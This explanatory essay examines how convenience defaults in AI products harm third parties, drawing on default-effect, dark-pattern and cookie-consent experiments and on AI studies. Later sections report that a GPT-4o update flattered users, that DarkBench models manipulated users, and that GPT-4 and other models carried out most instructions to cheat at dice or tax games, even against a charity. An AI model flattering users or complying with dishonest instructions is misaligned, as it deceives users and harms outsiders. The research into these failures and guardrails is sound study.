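# Convenience defaults in AI products and the harm they do to people who are not the user

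## Defaults, friction and the person who is not the customer

An airline customer asks an AI assistant to change a booking. The assistant saves the customer a minute by making the change without first listing the travellers it affects. Another passenger on the same reservation, who never dealt with the assistant, loses a seat. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) mention a cancelled passenger of this sort in *When Agents Act Unwatched* to make the point that the person who grants permission may not be the one who later needs a remedy.

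AI products contain many design choices like the missing list of travellers. Companies usually make these choices so that the person who pays or logs in meets as few obstacles as possible. This is mostly harmless, as when a music app skips a confirmation box, but some of the steps designers remove protected people other than the customer.

A *default* is what a product does if nobody changes a setting. Defaults matter because many people never open the settings, an effect measured in experiments. In April 2025, when 500 million people a week used its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". This referred to users' preferences, but a default can also affect people who have no access to the settings, such as a stranger in the background of a user's photograph.

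*Friction* is any step, delay, question or refusal between a user wanting something and getting it. The *account holder* is the person or firm that controls an AI system through a login, subscription or device, and a *third party* is anyone affected by the system who neither controls it nor agreed to its use. These are roles, so the passenger who lost a seat may be the account holder of another assistant that evening. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or using websites.

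Economists call the passenger's loss an *externality*, a cost of a transaction that falls on someone outside it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the idea to AI systems and add the conditions that the people affected did not agree and that whoever benefits does not compensate them. Their examples include surveillance and unfair screening of job applicants. They also count benefits to outsiders, such as those from a tool that speeds up scientific discovery.

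### Three relations that look alike

Complaints about badly behaved software tend to run together three different situations.

Sometimes the firm profits at its own user's expense. A *dark pattern* is an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the firm's benefit. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start and six screens to cancel.

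Sometimes the system harms the person it works for, as when an agent told to tidy a disk deletes its owner's files. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. *Owner-Harm* (2026) formally defines this kind of failure. Let U be the value the owner places on a state of affairs, s₀ the state before the agent acts and s′ the state afterwards. Owner-harm occurs when U(s′) < U(s₀) and at least one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change.

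That formula leaves out a stranger's losses unless the owner happens to care about them. The booking example needs a second function, V, for the value the outsider places on the same states. The outsider ends up worse off, V(s′) < V(s₀), while the owner does not, U(s′) ≥ U(s₀), so the system works for its user against somebody else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives an example in which nobody means any harm. An operator sets up an agent to monitor prices but misconfigures it, and it sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, which slows down for its other users. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

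*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) lists six ways an AI system can favour one party too much, including all three of these situations. It warns that developers may put users ahead of non-users, especially where the risk of harm is diffuse.

The distinction matters because these harms need different remedies. Giving users more control and fewer obstacles helps against dark patterns, while making an agent follow its owner's wishes more closely helps when it buys unwanted plane tickets. Neither remedy helps the passenger who lost a seat, and both could make that passenger's position worse. Real events can also fall into more than one category. An agent that sends an insulting message in its owner's name hurts both the recipient and the owner. The firm usually gains when its product favours the user over an outsider, because satisfied customers stay.

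### Two meanings of "aligned"

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* when it pursues the right goals, but they have not always specified whose goals those are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society and takes account of the welfare of everyone it affects. Paul Christiano's much-cited definition, on which a system is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", describes direct alignment. So does the term "user-alignment" in the paper by Shavit and colleagues, which means a system's tendency to follow the goals that a user specifies.

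Direct alignment takes three steps: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to turn it into the right actions. Social alignment takes the same steps, but the wishes to work out include those of other people. A system can therefore do what its operator wants and still fail other people.

Korinek and Balwit illustrate this with an invented character, Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation. In one version of the story, Mark is dismayed, and the case is a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a version of what he wanted. In another, he learns of the polarisation and changes nothing, and the failure is social because the system is doing what he is content for it to do. The software and the damage are the same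 in both versions, but an engineer who checked only whether the system did what Mark wanted would find a fault only in the first.

The booking assistant fits the same pattern. It served the customer badly too if the customer would have been horrified to learn about the other passenger, but nothing malfunctioned if the customer did not care. *Misaligned deployed behaviour*, meaning conduct of a released system that departs from what it should do, has to cover both cases, which requires judging the conduct by its effects on third parties as well as on the user.

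A standard of "acceptable to everyone affected" has to allow for some people losing something. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company which improves its AI system may take customers from a rival, a serious loss for the rival that most societies permit and even want. People also disagree on many questions, and no voting rule reliably turns their disagreements into one consistent ranking of outcomes. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more modest standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it respects the preferences on which a society generally agrees, such as saving lives. For the rest, the aim is to weigh externalities properly rather than eliminate them.

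There is also a danger on the other side. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants that are "loyal but not too loyal", yet their six failures include a system that limits a user's freedom unduly for the sake of some collective goal. Protecting one person can cost others, too. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten, a legal right to have information about oneself erased, which helps the person who asks for erasure at the expense of those who want to search or publish. An outsider's objection is a reason to look at a design, and it does not settle the matter. (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, also find obedience to intent insufficient, but their worry is that people lose control over their own goals.)

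### What product teams measure

A company may leave out a cheap protective step against a real harm partly because of how its teams choose between versions of a product. The standard method is the A/B test. A random group of real users gets the new version, and the team compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one (Schultzberg, 2026, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*). Typical measures are sign-ups, completed tasks and retention (the share of users who come back). Even a 0.5% change in revenue or customer retention can matter a good deal to a business, according to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019).

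The best documented AI example is an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measures in its A/B tests, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The new version did well on these measures. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team in charge of the chatbot's tone found it too eager to flatter. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company later wrote that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. The pressure to increase use continued, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal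 memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In this episode, a company settled an internal argument by going with its user figures. The flattery was aimed at users, so the episode does not show harm to outsiders. Users complained publicly at once, and the company reversed course within days. A third party has no thumbs-down button. When Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties and one clearly described a way for a person to contest what a system had done. That one came from general design work on contestable AI, not from a description of a working agent. They chose documents rich in technical detail, one person did the coding, and companies may have procedures that they do not publish, so the counts are weak evidence of how often recourse exists, though they suggest that public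 documents seldom describe it.

A/B tests also miss harm to outsiders for a statistical reason. The method assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on which version others received. If a new photo editor leads its users to embarrass more bystanders, the bystanders without accounts are in neither group. Bystanders with accounts are split randomly between the two groups, so their distress cancels out in the comparison.

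Nandy, Basu and colleagues (2019), researchers at the professional network LinkedIn, observe in *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* that such tests often focus on direct users, and that effects on people whom a recommendation touches indirectly are hard to measure. They compared two ways of ranking LinkedIn's newsfeed. When they changed only what members themselves saw, as in an ordinary test, they found no significant difference in how much response those members' own posts received. When they also adjusted other people's feeds, to imitate a world in which everybody had the new ranking, 1.34% more members received at least one like, comment or share. The indirect effect was a benefit, and the ordinary comparison had missed it. Firms can evidently measure such effects on account holders if they make the effort, but people without accounts leave them no data to work with.

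Companies do consider outsiders in other ways. OpenAI's 2025 account describes safety evaluations that can block a release and that focus mostly on direct harms by a malicious user. This focus covers an attacker's potential victims but leaves a gap for people harmed by a user who is in a hurry and has no bad intentions, like the booking customer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, a company considers adding a consent check to an app with 1,000,000 users. The check is a screen that asks whether the other people involved have agreed. It lowers the share of users who finish the task from 40% to 30%. Without the check, 2% of uses harm someone, and the check stops 90% of those harmful uses.

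| | Without the check | With the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed uses | 400,000 | 300,000 | −100,000 |
| Harmful uses | 8,000 | 800 | −7,200 |
| Harmless uses | 392,000 | 299,200 | −92,800 |

The firm's test measures only the top row: 100,000 lost uses, a fall of a quarter, in a business where half a per cent can matter. Worse, it counts the 7,200 prevented harms as losses. Society gives up about 12.9 harmless uses for each harmful one it avoids (92,800 against 7,200), so the check is worthwhile if the average harm outweighs about 13 harmless uses. If a harmless use is worth a dollar to the person who makes it, the average harm has to exceed roughly 13 dollars. An unwanted sexual image of a real woman easily does more harm than that, but a mildly unflattering holiday picture may not.

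The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If only 0.2% of uses did harm, one harm would have to outweigh about 138 harmless uses. If the check were clumsy and drove away a quarter of all users regardless of what they were doing, the figure would be 49. A well-designed check that reduced completed uses by only two percentage points, with the original harm rate, would bring it below 2. Much of the dispute over friction is in effect about these quantities, and a firm that has measured only completed uses cannot settle it. Competition complicates the calculation, because users who abandon the task may go to a rival that has no check, and some of the 7,200 harms may then happen there.

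### Four questions for each case

Whether a convenience default is to blame for a particular harm depends on four questions:

1. Was there a default, or a step that the designers had removed?
2. Did it serve the account holder?
3. Did it harm an outsider?
4. Would a different default have prevented the harm?

The opening question separates product design from determined misuse, because someone who defeats several safeguards to cause harm did not rely on a default. Asking whom the setting served excludes dark patterns and agents that damage their owners. A rival's lost sales do not count as harm to outsiders, and exposure to a risk that never led to injury is weaker evidence than an injury.

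The question about prevention is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. Several parties can usually share the credit or blame. In the plane ticket example, Shavit and colleagues note that the developer could have built a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. A different default may also achieve nothing. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who face constant approval requests stop reading them. A request that appears after the payment or message has gone out is also too late to prevent harm.

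Suppose the maker of the price-monitoring agent discussed earlier shipped it with no limit on the number of queries. This default spared the operator a setting but harmed other customers of the service that the agent flooded. A modest limit that the operator could deliberately raise would very probably have prevented the harm. It would not have stopped an operator who meant to knock the service offline, because they could have raised the limit on the settings page.

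## What experiments show about defaults and added steps

A query limit on the price-monitoring agent would protect the other company's customers only if most operators left it switched on. Psychologists and economists have measured how often people leave a default setting unchanged and how much a small obstacle changes what they do. Their results make it plausible that the limit would work, although most of the experiments involve people making choices for themselves.

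### How strongly defaults pull

In a typical experiment, some people see a form with a box already ticked, which they can untick (*opt-out*). Others see the same form with the box empty and have to tick it to get the option (*opt-in*). The default effect is the difference between the two groups in how many people end up with the option.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets from 55 studies of this kind, with 73,675 participants in all. They put the results on a common scale, Cohen's d, which for amounts such as money donated is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation:

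d = (M_opt-out − M_opt-in) / SD_pooled

The average effect size was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.63 after adjusting for results from the same study or article. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points, for example from 36% to 63%. This is a large effect for such a cheap intervention. Jachimowicz and colleagues compare the 0.68 average with an average of 0.23 for healthy-eating measures such as nutrition labels and different plate sizes.

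The results varied widely, however. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the average is a poor guide to a default's effect in a particular product.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, which suggests that they matter in commercial AI products too. Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on whether a choice mainly benefited the chooser or other people, and found no difference. The studies varied so much that they could easily have missed a real one, but the result gives no reason to think that users will switch off a setting merely because it protects somebody else. Organ donation is the best-known example of a default that benefits a stranger. Registration rates are in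 the high nineties in countries where people are donors unless they object, and far lower where they have to sign up. These countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Why people leave settings alone

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why people tend to keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the form (*endorsement*). Or they may treat the preselected option as something they already have, and judge the alternatives by what they would lose by switching (*endowment*).

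To compare these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, though the endowment result weakened in one reanalysis. Surprisingly, ease made no detectable difference, but the researchers urge caution because the coders' ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. In practice, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

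If defaults work partly by implying endorsement, they can also affect users who are willing to open the settings. A user who trusts a company may take its default as a sign that the practice is acceptable, including for other people, and see no reason to look further.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence when people decided quickly. When people took longer, the default had little or no advantage. A product designed to speed users through a task is therefore likely to make its own defaults more powerful.

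### Obstacles that serve the company

Dark patterns are the best-studied case of firms using defaults and obstacles for their own ends. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites, put products in the basket and went to the checkout. The program grouped similar pieces of text from some 53,000 product pages, and the researchers searched the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. They also identified 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns. The study could not show whether the patterns work, and it probably undercounted them, because its method could not detect tricks that rely on colour or layout.

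Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested that on large samples of American adults. Participants answered survey questions about privacy and then read that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee afterwards. This was untrue, as the researchers explained at the end. One group could accept or decline without any steering. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the choice was between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who picked the other options had to state that they did not wish to protect their data. A third group faced the same screens followed by pages of text with ten-second countdowns and a confusing final question. Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in slides for California's privacy regulator:

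| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No dark pattern | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

About 13% of people shown the aggressive version expressed anger, compared with 6% in each of the other groups, and 11% abandoned the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance and provoked no meaningful backlash. It would have looked like an improvement in an A/B test, with more sign-ups and hardly anyone leaving.

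Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a further experiment with 3,777 people, varying the monthly price between $8.99 and $38.99. Acceptance was 19.8% at the lowest price and 17.3% at the highest, which was not a statistically significant difference. The free first month probably explains some of why price made so little difference, since nearly three-quarters of participants thought it at least somewhat likely that they would cancel after it. Half the participants also had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, which counted as acceptance, and half of those who did so did not realise they had accepted anything.

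The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two colleagues asked more than 1,700 people to sign up for a mock video-streaming site, which involved making six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to pick the most private settings throughout, but dark patterns still led many of these people to give up information. A user who wants to protect somebody else's privacy could presumably fail in the same way.

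### Cookie banners

Websites use small files called cookies to recognise and track visitors, and many sites show a banner asking permission to use them. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied these banners under realistic conditions. Their 563 American participants installed a browser extension that showed one of six banner designs at random when they visited a new site and, where possible, passed their choice on to the site. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

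When shown a neutral cookie banner during ordinary browsing, 61% of people accepted all cookies and 14% rejected them. Hiding the "reject" button behind a settings menu reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Hiding the "accept" button reduced acceptance by 43 points. Appearance evidently matters much less than extra clicks, since changes in colour and order moved acceptance by less than four points.

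When people no longer had an "accept" button in front of them, rejections rose by about 9 points, while the share who closed the banner without choosing rose by 30. Most American websites treat a closed banner as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejection. The effect of a consent step therefore depends heavily on what the product does when somebody dismisses it. If a product asks the user about other people's consent and treats a closed window as a yes, the extra step will do little for those people.

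In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same techniques can push people towards privacy. They ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. British participants thought they were rating the design of eight news websites, each opening with a consent request. The requests used different combinations of a preselected answer, a coloured button and an extra step.

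In the first experiment, with 228 people, these nudges all favoured tracking. Participants agreed to tracking 93.8% of the time, and the nudges had no detectable effect. In the second, with 255 people, the nudges favoured refusal, a reversal that the researchers call "bright patterns", and agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting refusal doubled the odds that a participant would refuse, and adding an extra step before "agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. The coloured button again made no notable difference.

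Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of cookie banners have taught people to click "agree", which left the dark patterns little room to raise agreement further. The overall drop in agreement comes from comparing two separate groups of volunteers, so it is less certain than the effects of the individual nudges. A protective default can also change what people do without making them better informed. Participants misremembered 15.3% of their choices in the second experiment, which used bright patterns, against 2.6% in the first.

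### Chatbots

A chatbot can steer people through what it writes as well as through buttons. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, assembled 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of conduct:

- favouring the developer's own products
- feigning friendship to keep the user coming back
- dishonestly reinforcing the user's opinions
- posing as a person
- producing harmful material
- "sneaking", which means altering the sense of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

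Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and three models judged the answers, with human experts checking samples. The judges found the conduct in question in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common form, at 79%, and dishonest agreement the least common, at 13%.

These figures do not measure how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use, because the prompts were meant to provoke manipulation. The models are also several generations old, and Kran and colleagues tested them without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The study did not measure whether the answers changed what users believed or did.

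The category of harmful material fits awkwardly with the others. Kran and colleagues describe it as harmful to users, but advice on committing a crime mainly endangers the victim, and the person who asked for it may be satisfied. Refusing such a request adds friction for the user to protect someone else. Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to 15% of these prompts, and Mistral 7B to 86%. Because the benchmark averages all six categories, a developer could improve a model's score by making it more honest with users, even if it still answered the same dangerous requests.

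### Whether users want the convenient option

Companies can object that a convenient default gives users what they want and spares them a pointless question. Experiments can test this. If it is true, most people should choose the default option even when the alternative is equally easy to choose, and should switch back to it if the company changes the default. They should also know what they have agreed to and be content with it later.

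Only 11% of people accepted the data protection plan without any steering, so making acceptance the default would go against what most people chose. A clear majority did accept cookies on a neutral banner. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, among the designs they compared, users would be best off with one that shows every option plainly and treats a closed banner as acceptance. In a January 2026 version of the study, Lin (2026) generalizes the principle to defaulting to what the majority prefers, and reports similar attitudes to privacy in a European sample.

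The same research supports the complaint that too many questions are a burden. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner during ordinary browsing. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site had one, the time spent would cost each user about $4 a week at the average American wage. They also estimate that a single privacy setting in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to users than the best banner, mainly because it would save time. The exact sum depends on how one values a few seconds of irritation, but the study is good evidence that removing a repeated step can help the people who have to take it.

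Even so, about 30% of participants intended to refuse cookies, and many of those who closed the banner misunderstood what would happen. Of the few who opened the settings and picked particular types of cookie, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and site functions, and only 7% allowed those for advertising. This group was small and probably unusual, but its choices suggest that some people who click "accept all" want a working website and tolerate the other cookies.

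Agreement dropped sharply between Graßl and colleagues' two experiments, so another possibility is that many people have no strong preference. This weakens the company's objection. If users barely care about a setting, a default that protects other people inconveniences them little, and the minority who do care can change it. The objection is stronger where users care a lot and the protective step is slow or comes up constantly.

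Even if every user wants the convenient option, understands it and never regrets it, this shows only that U(s′) ≥ U(s₀), in the notation used earlier for the booking assistant. It is not evidence about V, the outsider's valuation. Farronato and colleagues estimate which banner is best for the people who see it. They state that they leave out effects on outsiders, although economists have shown that one person's decision to share data can affect other people's privacy by helping firms draw inferences about them.

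### The person who never sees the screen

Most remedies for dark patterns require companies to improve the screen by explaining what will happen, offering a way out, or making it as easy to refuse as to accept. These changes can help the user, but they help a third party only if the user reads the explanation, cares about the third party and acts accordingly. In the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues, participants said they had read the whole consent text in 10% of cases and none of it in 40%, even though the text concerned their own data.

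An invented example shows how little an opt-out in the user's hands can do for somebody else. Suppose a messaging app asks each new user for permission to upload the phone's address book. The question is clear and the two buttons are the same size, but the people listed in the address book never see it. If a share a of users agree, and somebody appears in the address books of n users who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them uploads that person's details is

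P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

The person stays out of the company's records only if all five users refuse. At the 61% acceptance rate from the neutral cookie banner, the chance that at least one agrees is about 99%. If the app makes agreeing harder and the rate falls to 19%, roughly the level when Farronato and colleagues hid the "accept" button, the chance is still 65%. If the app uploads nothing unless a user goes looking for the setting, and 3% do so, the chance drops to 14%. A strong default therefore lowers the chance far more than a well-designed question does, and it works without asking each user to think about the people in the address book. The outsider still has no say unless the company lets people who do not use the app block the upload of their own details.

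Rules written for users can get in the way of protecting other people. Strahilevitz recommends a symmetry principle, under which a firm that asks "Are you sure?" when somebody declines a service must also ask when somebody accepts it. This sensibly protects users from being pushed into a subscription, but outsiders often need a design that requires more steps to expose somebody than to leave them alone. Strahilevitz does allow firms to put obstacles in front of options that few consumers would prefer. However, a consent check that slows down something most users want to do would fail that test, however much it helped other people. Such a check is still not a dark pattern, since it protects strangers and reduces the firm's sign-ups.

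The finding that small obstacles change behaviour should apply to AI products, but the size of the effect may differ. A cookie banner appears before anything has happened, while an agent may take dozens of actions after a single instruction, and asking permission for each one creates other problems. The experiments also don't show whether an obstacle stops the right people. This matters most when the user could gain at a stranger's expense, which was not the case in the experiments on cookies and subscriptions.

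## Experiments on handing a dishonest task to a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which the user can gain at somebody else's expense by having a machine cheat. The experiments tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when a machine will do the cheating, and whether the machine carries out the request.

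### Rules, examples and a dial

Most of the experiments used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everybody saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The extra 25 cents came from the researchers, whom participants were unlikely to feel sorry for. Even so, behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

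In the first experiment, with 597 Americans, one group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups left the reporting to a machine and differed in how they instructed it:

- **Explicit rules.** Participants stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to specify, for example, that a one should become a six.
- **Training data.** Participants chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to imitate. One set was honest, one sometimes over-reported, and one always gave a six.
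- **A goal.** Participants set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The machines were simple programs. The dial, for instance, set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to it. A second experiment, with 801 people, was identical except that participants with access to a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever interface they had.

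| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants | Number, first experiment | Number, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 152 | 205 |
| A machine following rules | about 75% | 142 | 104 |
| A machine imitating chosen data | about 50% | 150 | 103 |
| A machine given a goal | about 15% | 153 | 99 |

In the second experiment, the machine rows include only people who chose to delegate. In the first, people were randomly assigned an interface, so the interface itself caused the differences in honesty. Replacing the rules with a dial lowered honesty by about 60 percentage points. Even the people who wrote rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

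The measure of honesty differed slightly between groups. Anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, although a middle setting might look like a sensible compromise. This probably inflates the dial group's figure for dishonesty, but it cannot explain most of it. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated fully, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared reported totals instead of sorting people into categories.

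### A request nobody has to state

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself as a liar. A person who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly asked for a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without stating the request, and can tell others, or themselves, that the machine chose the method. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form feels different from asking them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

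Like many convenient products, the dial removed a step. Users no longer had to decide what the machine should do and tell it explicitly. That step had been an obstacle for dishonest users.

Participants might not have understood what the dial did. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this possibility in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, with two changes to a similar game. One change added an explanation of how each setting would make the algorithm behave. Participants understood it but cheated as much as before. The other replaced labels like "maximize profit" with labels like "maximize cheating", which reduced dishonesty substantially. The comfort of a neutral label therefore seems a better explanation for the cheating than ignorance. Companies are unlikely to label their own products this way, but the experiment shows that wording can deter people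 without adding a screen or a delay.

Vague instructions did not always lead to so much cheating. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as they would for a chatbot, and could be as evasive as they liked. One participant wrote, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. By the writers' own account, only about 25% of the instructions were meant to ask for any cheating, roughly the same share as in the group that wrote rules. Outside raters put the share at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at more than they admitted. Both figures are far below the figure of about 85% for the dial.

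One possible reason is that the dial suggested cheating to people. A setting called "maximize profit" implies that the designers consider it a legitimate choice, much as a default can imply endorsement, while someone facing an empty text box has to think of cheating unprompted. The experiments did not separate the effect of this suggestion from the comfort of giving vague instructions.

Participants in this experiment wrote one instruction for a person and another for a machine, and they did not ask the machine to cheat detectably more than the person. The evidence that people cheat more through a machine than when they do the task themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cheat more through a machine than through another person.

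### What people and language models did with the instructions

Köbis and colleagues passed the written instructions to 975 other people and to GPT‑4, then a widely used OpenAI model. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. People and GPT‑4 both followed instructions to report honestly more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied in 42% of cases and GPT‑4 in 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

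Even if people ask no more of a machine than they would of a person, replacing the person with a machine more than doubles the amount of full cheating, because it removes somebody who might have refused. About 15 in every 100 instructions requested full cheating. Human agents would cheat fully on roughly six of those 15, and GPT‑4 on about 14. The researchers found the same gap when they swapped the instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people.

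Three other models of the period behaved similarly. GPT‑4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

### A version in which a charity pays

The die-roll task has no identifiable victim, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the work with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. The researchers took 35% of the declared income and gave it to the Red Cross, which most participants said they supported. A participant who earned a dollar and declared nothing kept an extra 35 cents at the charity's expense, just as the account holder in the booking example gains at an outsider's expense.

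The 695 participants who wrote usable instructions wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and a person to declare 85.0%. This gap is statistically reliable but small, amounting to less than a cent of lost donations for each dollar earned. The agents differed much more in how often they complied with dishonest instructions. Human agents carried out 26% of the instructions to declare nothing, while GPT‑4 carried out 61%.

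Both figures are lower than those for the dice task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion is a well-known wrong, which may have made the models more cautious. If so, a model's training protects outsiders best against well-known wrongs. Cancelling another passenger's seat to save a customer a minute is not one of these, so a model may treat it more like misreporting a die roll than like tax evasion.

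### Wordings that reduced compliance

The researchers added a *guardrail*, a sentence meant to discourage cheating, and tested three wordings for the die-roll task. The mildest stated that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity", a line that GPT‑4 distilled from the published values of AI companies. A more specific one described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest. The strictest stated that "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each sentence either in the system prompt, which holds the background instructions that a company gives a model, or at the end of the user's message.

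The ban at the end of the user's message worked best with every model. GPT‑4 also stopped cheating in most cases under the other five versions, but GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating under all five. In the tax game, any of the three sentences at the end of the user's message made the models mostly honest, except for Llama. The specific reminder in the system prompt made no detectable difference in that game.

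A user who wants to cheat will not add a ban on cheating. A company could add one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a separate sentence for it. It may also have little incentive to do so. Nils Köbis argues in *Tempted to cheat?* that models that comply with questionable requests may attract more users than strict ones. This is consistent with one of the team's supplementary experiments, in which participants who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

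Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always be able to do a task themselves, perhaps by default, since 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do so in future. This is easy to arrange for a tax form but defeats the purpose of an agent bought to save work. Köbis also favours limits on goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Such limits would burden the many people with honest goals, so a plainer label or a question about method seems a better first step where it is enough to deter dishonest users.

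### How far the results carry

Agne Kajackaite, an economist who took no part in the research, told Scientific American that it was "well executed" and had "high statistical power", so chance is not the main worry. It is less clear whether the results apply elsewhere. The participants were American volunteers on an online research platform, and they could gain at most 25 cents from the dice. With real taxes, the risk of a fine should make people more careful, but the chance to save thousands of dollars should tempt more of them to cheat. Machines may also leave better records than human helpers do, but Rahwan points out that nobody can tell from a log containing the words "maximize my profit" whether the user meant them innocently. An outsider who complains may therefore find it hard to prove that anybody intended the harm.

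Delegation can also make people more generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where everyone in a group may lose money unless the members together contribute enough. A selfish player in that game can lose money too, whereas in the tax game only the charity lost. Delegating to a machine therefore does not make people behave worse under all incentives.

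The compliance figures are more dated than the findings about people, because developers have since replaced all four language models. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models more honest in moral dilemmas. This is some reason to expect less compliance today, but a model that is honest when facing its own dilemma may still cheat when a user tells it to.

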